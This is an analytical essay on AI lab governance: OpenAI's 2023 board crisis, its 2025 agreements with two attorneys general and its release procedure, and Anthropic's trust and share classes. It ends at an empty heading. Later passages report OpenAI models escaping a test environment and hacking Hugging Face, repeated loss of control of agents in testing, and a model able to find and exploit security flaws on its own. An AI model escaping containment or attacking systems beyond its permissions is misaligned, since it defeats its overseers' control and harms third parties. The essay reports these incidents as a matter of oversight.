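When the board acted, investors were already preparing to buy shares from employees. That sale, completed in February 2024 at the $80 billion valuation, would have been in grave doubt if the company had collapsed. In text messages sent while Microsoft was discussing whether to take on the staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Divided equally among 770 people, the lower figure is about $32 million each, although senior staff presumably held far more than most.

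The staff therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back. But if Microsoft had covered their equity, leaving would have cost them little, so their threat to leave was easy to believe.

Money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever voted for the dismissal even though his shares were then worth about $4 billion, which probably made him the largest individual shareholder. He testified that he was not worried about losing the shares.

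### The WilmerHale review

As part of the settlement, the new board promised an independent review. Taylor and Summers formed the committee in charge of it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. It did not publish the report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted.

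According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons. It found that the directors acted within their broad discretion and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company. But it also found that they rushed, gave important stakeholders no notice, and neither held a full inquiry nor let Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

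That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. The published findings also leave open whether Altman had misled the directors, which is what most people wanted to know.

WilmerHale also concluded that concerns about product safety or security did not prompt the decision. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, unless the directors were complaining that Altman had misled them about safety checks, not that any particular product was dangerous. That distinction may be fair, but a board that can't rely on what it is told about safety reviews can't oversee safety, even if the model in question is harmless. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the lawyers gave to these episodes without the full report.

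The committee's independence is also open to question, because both of its members joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned his own long connection to Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man. After the review, the board endorsed Altman's return, restored his seat, elected three more directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

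### Right but powerless

The directors may have judged Altman correctly and lost because others held the real power. The 2026 trial did not decide whether they were right about him, since the jury found that Musk had sued too late, but it produced considerable evidence in their favour. Murati's testimony is the most telling, because she had campaigned for Altman's return. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and said the problems continued after he came back.

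David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume its version of the facts was true, so his testimony is not evidence of what Altman did.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all voted to dismiss Altman, so they have a reason to defend the decision. Much of the memo came from Murati, which makes the four witnesses less independent of one another than they look. The directors still seem to have had good reason to distrust Altman, but it is less clear that they had to dismiss him that week.

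The board did have some power. The dismissal took effect at once, the board appointed two successors in three days, and nobody could legally force the directors out. But they did not control the resources the company depended on. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, money and computing power, and it already had rights to the technology. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and a close associate of Musk, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

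On this reading, a board needs more than the right to hire and fire. It could insist that investors agree not to recruit the lab's staff during a leadership dispute, and that no single investor both supplies the computing power and holds a licence to the models. It would also need enough money of its own to keep the lab running for some months. Investors would want something in return for such terms, or would invest in a lab that did not ask for them, which is presumably why OpenAI did not have them.

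### A power used badly

The directors' own account of the process supports a harsher verdict. Sutskever called it "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the witnesses his memo named. Investors learned of the decision too late to be reassured. The board also relied on Murati without making sure of her support. According to Toner, Murati had said she did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, but Toner thought it was Murati's own support that would make it legitimate. "She didn't realize that she was the wind," Toner testified, as Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati never told her team that her complaints had helped bring about the dismissal.

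The directors had an argument for secrecy. If Altman had learned of their plans, he might have won over one of the four directors or forced someone off the board, which by their account he had already tried to do. That justifies keeping quiet until 17 November, but not staying vague afterwards, when Altman was out of office and his supporters were giving their own account. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". A few concrete examples, such as the GPT-4 reviews or the startup fund, would have given employees evidence to weigh against that claim.

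A better explanation probably would not have been enough, since Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than anyone and both signed the letter. By Monday the practical choice was between bringing Altman back and losing nearly all the staff, and no account of his past conduct could change that. Better preparation would have helped the board mainly by winning it support before Microsoft made its offer.

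On this reading, a board should prepare differently, and most of the changes are easy to make. An outside law firm could have interviewed Murati and the other witnesses in confidence. The directors could have suspended Altman during an inquiry, which would have given him a hearing and let them reverse course. They could have had a successor ready who had seen the evidence and agreed to defend the decision in public. While relations with its chief executive are still good, a lab's board could settle all of this in a written removal procedure.

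### The staff as a check

The staff's defenders can point out that the letter was right about the process. The signatories wrote that the way the board had dismissed Altman "jeopardized all of this work", and WilmerHale later criticised much the same failings. Murati had more reason than most to welcome the dismissal, but she also testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If almost everyone who has to carry out a mission thinks the board is wrecking it, the directors should at least have to answer them.

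As overseers, though, the staff did badly on most of the tests that apply to a board. They had little of the evidence, because neither the board nor Murati had shared it, and they had large sums at stake. They also did not act entirely independently of Altman, who asked Murati by text whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. Colleagues and managers could see who had signed, and the chief technology officer's name was at the top, so a doubtful employee would have needed some courage not to sign. The 97% majority is therefore better evidence of how much pressure the staff could apply than of what each of them believed.

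The letter also made demands that employees did not know enough to justify. They could judge that the board had explained itself poorly, and they could reasonably have asked for its reasons or an outside inquiry. Instead, they demanded that every director resign and that Altman return. The inquiry came after his return, under directors appointed as part of the settlement. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during these events, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

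A board that took the staff seriously as a check would give them a role before a crisis. It could hear senior researchers in confidence every year without the chief executive present. With such meetings, OpenAI's directors would not have had to depend on one executive's screenshots. The board could also commit to giving staff written reasons within a day or two of a dismissal and holding a secret ballot on whether to ask for an outside review. The ballot would let employees object without having to choose, in front of their managers, between the chief executive and the board.

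## OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, 2025

By 2024 the directors who had taken over after the crisis were planning to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business, which had made the crisis possible. The nonprofit was a charity, so the plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. After a year of negotiation with them, the nonprofit stayed in control and OpenAI made written promises about who could stop a model's release.

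### Why a charity answers to the state

A charity has no shareholders to object when it strays from its purpose, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to organise, so state law has an official act for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated in 2015, that official is the attorney general. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

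The attorneys general's job was to protect the charity's assets, not to regulate AI as such, and its most important asset was control of the company. If the charity gave up that control on bad terms, they could ask a court to intervene. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also say they exist to benefit humanity. But no charity controls either company, so charity law gives an attorney general no comparable power over them.

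### The first plan and its opponents

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants, with little control over the company. OpenAI wanted the change in order to raise money. Its old structure capped investors' profits, an arrangement that *The OpenAI Governance Transition* describes as arcane and off-putting to investors. When the Japanese company SoftBank agreed in April 2025 to invest $40 billion, part of the sum depended on such a change.

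Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to analyse the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

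Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, doubted that the nonprofit still had much control over OpenAI. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023, and urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business.

After prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, OpenAI reversed its plan in 2025 and kept its nonprofit in control. The nonprofit would be called the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum dated 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* acknowledges that the company made several changes because of the talks and says the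 company is better as a result.

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. The Foundation received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and kept control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to the attorneys general. The coalition still considered the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but much better than the original proposal.

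### What OpenAI promised

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that let it appoint and remove every director. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these terms. They protect the Foundation against investors but not against its own board, which may give up the special shares.

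On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must also weigh stockholders' financial interests. For example, if delaying a model for three months would cost OpenAI several billion dollars, and the delay is a safety issue, the directors have to ignore the cost.

The agreements' effect depends largely on what counts as a safety issue. Releasing a model is both a safety decision and a commercial one, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it distinguishes the two. A director could also argue in good faith that OpenAI can't steer AI towards humanity's benefit if it falls behind its competitors, which would make financial considerations part of the mission.

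The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation, and it can halt a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, during both development and deployment. This right may let the committee intervene earlier than its power to halt a release does, but the contract is not public.

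The committee's chair cannot serve as a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and must receive any safety information its directors receive. That is an improvement on November 2022, when Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, but it helps only if executives keep the company's board informed.

The attorneys general also secured rights to information. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the office 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in the Foundation's own rights. It must also notify the office before making material changes to the safety committee's authority. Bonta can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review the transactions that require 21 days'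 notice. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

These duties mostly concern the company's structure. No clause specifically requires OpenAI to tell Bonta about an accident, a failed safety test or a dispute between the committee and the chief executive. He would have to ask at a meeting, or hope that OpenAI raised it under its general duty to provide timely information about its operations.

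OpenAI's agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta sets no penalty for a breach, but Bonta can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. His promise not to object to OpenAI's restructuring holds only if the company gave him complete and accurate information. OpenAI can't end the agreement without his written consent.

### How a model gets released

A release decision starts well below the committee. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that crosses the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. The decision then passes through four stages.

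1. Staff test the model and write reports on what it can do and which safeguards they plan.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can recommend release, ask for further evaluation or recommend stronger safeguards.
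3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it, and the committee can halt the release.

The chief executive or his delegate still appoints the advisory group. Its members serve one-year terms, so one who objects too often may not be reappointed.

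Astra, a model OpenAI developed in 2026, strained the procedure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The framework, last updated in April 2025, required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but the framework did not yet specify any. OpenAI had paused some of the work in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had also begun to revise the framework. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard for Astra while building the model.

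For a release like this one, the advisory group would have judged the new safeguards, Sam Altman or his delegate would have decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and the committee could have stopped him. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a further review, held before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release.

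The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Has the committee ever stopped a model?

The committee has delayed models but is not publicly known to have blocked one permanently. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for more information before its final review also caused delays on many other occasions. He recalled no pushback from the company.

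This is the best evidence that the committee does real work. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Kolter's testimony is a partial answer to that criticism. It also suggests that the committee sees some models before their release, rather than only acting after a complaint about the chief executive's decision.

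But Kolter's published testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A week's wait for a missing test result would be routine, while a delay of several months against the chief executive's wishes would show considerable independence. The committee has had its present authority since September 2024, so the delays may have come before the agreements with the attorneys general. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

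### Directors with two jobs

Kolter was at first the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. His experience should make it easier for his committee to spot a weak safety argument. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

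*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum. It accepts that Christiano fulfils the promise, although California's text refers to "one current" director, which could mean that an existing director should have given up a seat on the company's board. Either way, the nine directors who serve on both boards can outvote Kolter and Christiano on the Foundation's board. The agreement also doesn't require the safety committee's other members to stay off the company's board.

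Some overlap between the two boards is useful, because a wholly separate Foundation board could easily know too little about the business, as OpenAI's outside directors did in 2023. But the overlap also leaves most of the Foundation's directors judging their own decisions. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run a bank and a financial services company that buy OpenAI's products.

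OpenAI promised that most of the company's directors would be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. But the agreement lets the company's own board decide who meets that test. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, to remind them that their duty is to the mission.

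### The coalition's review

Not For Private Gain published its review of OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment. Staff of two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wrote the review. They judged each of 20 promises as follows.

| Verdict | Number of promises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's control of the company; the committee's power to halt releases |
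| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Committees of independent directors; the first annual report; the second Foundation-only director |

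The coalition found no definite breach. But nearly a year after OpenAI made the promises, it could confirm compliance with only a quarter of them, even though the attorneys general were supposed to be monitoring OpenAI. The coalition had to assume that OpenAI was keeping eight more, because the relevant contracts and meetings are private.

The coalition's most serious doubt concerns the duty to consider only the mission. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and the coalition argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided this. Even if so, careless engineering would not prove that directors put profit first. The directors may not have known about the earlier warning signs, which would be a failure of oversight rather than a breach of that duty. The coalition asks OpenAI to disclose what the committee knew about those signs.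 OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

The complaint about resources is easier to assess. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run its grant programmes, and still had no chief executive that September. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

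The company must lend the Foundation staff and technology free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the Foundation could probably have a team of safety analysts fairly soon if its directors wanted one. But borrowed staff would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would do better to hire at least a few of its own.

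The coalition also points out that OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. In May 2026 it published a narrower one to comply with new rules in California and the European Union, and it faces state fines if it breaks that framework. Only the older framework contains the promise to stop developing a Critical model. The older one also applies to models used inside the company, while the newer one largely concerns models released outside. Much of the release procedure therefore depends on OpenAI keeping its promises and on the committee's willingness to enforce them.

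Christiano's appointment dealt with one of the coalition's complaints. In its announcement, the Foundation linked the appointment to the 2025 commitments and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The announcement did not address the coalition's questions about what the committee had done or who worked for it.

### Who can enforce the mission in court

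If the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, most of the people it is supposed to benefit could not sue. Charity law generally leaves enforcement to the attorney general, partly to spare charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes their decisions. A donor may be able to sue if the gift created a charitable trust, which legally binds the recipient to use the money for a particular purpose.

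Elon Musk tried to use that exception. He helped to found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had made commitments to him that created a charitable trust, and that they had breached it by turning OpenAI into a mainly commercial business and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

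In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline passed was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

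The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether Musk's dealings with its founders had created a trust. But the case put Kolter, Taylor and the former directors under oath, which the attorneys general had not done, and most of what outsiders know about the committee's use of its powers comes from that testimony. Still, a charity is in a bad position when its only active enforcer is a business rival. Musk owns a large share of a competitor and would have gained if the court had broken up OpenAI's structure, whether or not that helped humanity.

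An attorney general has no such stake but has other loyalties. Voters in California and Delaware elect Bonta and Jennings, while the people OpenAI is meant to benefit live everywhere. A state also has some reason to be lenient with a company it wants to keep. California's agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in the state. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed that commitment alongside safety among his achievements.

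After the July incident, Bonta's office opened an investigation into OpenAI, served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 and sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, and then "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

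A company spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified. He told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

Bonta brought the case under consumer protection and public nuisance law, likely in part because those laws offer clearer remedies than charity law. He is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised him quarterly meetings and timely information, but he says even subpoenas have not produced a full list of the incidents.

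## Anthropic's trust, founder vote and employee vote after its stock listing

Anthropic has no charity above it for an attorney general to protect. The main check on its executives is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which its founders designed. When the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the founders received a majority of the general shareholder vote and employees received a separate, limited vote. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale added $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

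### What the trust can do

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021. The company spent two years reworking the plan and announced the result in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors answer to stockholders. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the public has no contract with it and can't charge for the risks it bears. Anthropic expected those risks to be unusually large for AI, so it made the trust a stockholder with no interest in profit.

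That stockholder is the trust, which holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

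Anthropic's trust can stop the company's decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports, but only indirectly. Under the registration statement, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can advise, and they can replace directors, who can then overrule the executives. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the trust to make sure, for example, that leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and did not prioritize being first to market above everything else. It did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

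Trustees have a fairly strong right to information on paper. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

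Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter in force just before the listing, gives two examples, which are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning gives trustees time to pressure or replace their directors, but it doesn't let them veto the step. Neither example covers the more common case of Anthropic releasing a new model to its own customers. Trustees would have to ask about such a release, which means knowing that there is something to ask about. Outside reviews, such as those by METR, could help them know when to ask.

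### Trustees and directors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, another charity; and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later.

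Only Shah, the chair, is still a trustee. Lichtenberg lists three others: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

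Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In the 2023 design, they had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Zinner describes the final prospectus as requiring advance notice to the board's nominating committee. The short terms are meant to make trustees review one another often, but they also mean that a trustee who displeases the other three or four can lose the seat within a year.

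The seats on the company's board have caused more trouble. In early October 2026 they looked like this, according to loops:

| Who elects them | Directors |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Preferred shareholders, who were mostly investors | Yasmin Razavi |

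Jay Kreps, a technology executive, had held the empty seat until he resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April, so directors elected by the trust outnumbered the others for about five weeks. The trust had a right to a majority but left the seat empty, and for the next four months or more the board was split three to three. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have had the deciding vote in a dispute between the two groups.

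Nothing suggests that Anthropic prevented the trust from filling the seat, and finding a qualified director without a conflict of interest may well take months. But if the trust's power depends on a majority of one, the trust should have a replacement ready.

Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. If that approval must come from the founders or the rest of the board, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

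### Five classes of stock

The listing divided Anthropic's stock into five classes, which separate votes from money almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
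| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Amazon and Google are the best-known holders of Class N. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares carried no general vote. If either sells those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally turn into Class A and gain a vote. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, in Class N shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund. That stake was worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83 a share.

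The co-founders also each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the same price, so they hold somewhat more than 50.1% of the general vote.

### Who would win

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general votes, and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues. If four of the seven founders agree on how to vote their share, they elect all three of the directors that the trust does not choose, even if every other shareholder objects.

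If the founders can't reach a majority, Class F copies the Class A vote. Say three founders support a candidate, three oppose her and one abstains. If Class A shareholders then back her by 60% to 40%, Class F's 501 votes split the same way, and she wins with 60% of the total. Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but if exactly three remain, two of them could cast all 501 votes.

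None of the 1,000 votes counts in choosing the trust's four directors. The founders also couldn't outnumber those directors by adding friendly ones, because the registration statement says the trust's directors must make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. But an authorised seat can be empty, as happened in 2026.

A takeover would need the consent of both the founders and the trust's directors. Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so the trust's four directors could block a merger at the board and the founders could block it at the shareholder vote. A bidder could bypass the board by buying shares directly from the public, but would get less than half of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors. This protects Anthropic from the takeover threat behind Hart and Zingales's "amoral drift".

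A dispute over a risky model is less predictable. Suppose the executives want to release a model that the trustees, having seen the test results, consider too dangerous. The trustees can't order Anthropic to wait. They would have to persuade their four directors to raise the matter, and those four could outvote the other three. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would halt the release or, as a last resort, dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders' votes would not prevent his dismissal. But the trustees would need to find out in time, agree among themselves and have willing replacements ready, and the executives might release the model in the meantime.

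A halt would also go against what Anthropic has told investors. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He adds that the company does not intend to slow down unless the whole industry does. Directors who stopped an important model for several months would be overruling the company's strategy as well as a single decision.

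The founders are better placed when they are cautious and shareholders are impatient. If Amodei delayed a profitable model, the public could not remove a director even by voting every Class A share against him. In the unusual case where the founders want to wait and the trust's directors want to release, the founders would lose the vote four to three unless they could change the trust itself.

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

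The founders' 50.1% would not be enough to change the charter under Delaware's usual rules. The board normally has to propose a change, and the trust elects most of the board. A class of stock also gets its own vote on any change that would harm its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share.

But from the start, Anthropic let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, which is the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter favour. Its 2023 announcement called this a "failsafe" and said that the required supermajorities would grow as the trust gained power. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees could also agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. If Anthropic kept to that design, the option of agreeing on a change with the directors ended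 in February 2026.

Neither account gave the size of the supermajority, but *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier charter that gives some idea. One of its clauses on the trust's stock required either the agreement of several groups, including founders and investors, or 85% of the general votes, not counting the trust's own. In the version in force before the listing, loops found that converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares also needed the trust's consent, and that nothing let other shareholders override it. From this, loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

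An 85% threshold would work very differently now that the founders have Class F. To reach it, they would need another 34.9 points of the public's 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes, and the public could never reach it without them. This is only an illustration, since the old threshold applied to classes of stock that no longer exist, but it shows how the founders' share can protect the trust from other investors while ensuring that nobody can undo it without the founders.

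Mowshowitz's reading is that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement is consistent with this but does not establish it. It confirms that employees, excluding the co-founders, receive Class E stock with votes on "certain limited matters", but doesn't say whether the trust's powers are among them. Neither the cover nor Mowshowitz's summary gives the majority each group would need, or says whether the two groups could dismiss trustees, narrow their powers or abolish the trust. It is fairly safe to say that an override without the trustees' consent has existed since 2023, but that founders and employees can now use it together is one careful reader's interpretation, and the exact conditions remain unclear.

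Those conditions matter a good deal. If the override needed two-thirds of employees after a month's notice, trustees would have time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. If it needed a bare majority at a day's notice, the founders could rally employees against the trustees as quickly as OpenAI's staff turned against its board, but with a legally binding vote instead of a letter.

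### A formal vote for the staff

OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees have some power under the company's rules, and the founders could not remove the trust's protection without them. That could be a useful check, because the founders would have to convince people who work on the models every day that the trustees were wrong, and those people could say no without resigning.

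Employees would have a conflict of interest in such a vote, though, because many also own ordinary shares. If the trustees had just halted a model and the share price had fallen, employees would have a strong financial reason to side with whoever promised to release it. They also work for the founders and could feel pressure to vote with them. A secret ballot would help with that pressure but wouldn't change the financial incentive.

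According to Popular AI, the trust and the founders together normally elect every director, so employees elect none. On the reading that gives employees the most power, their vote can help the founders defeat the trustees but cannot help the trustees defeat the founders. Employees who thought a release reckless would still have to rely on persuasion or on legal protections for whistleblowers.

### Complaints about the trust

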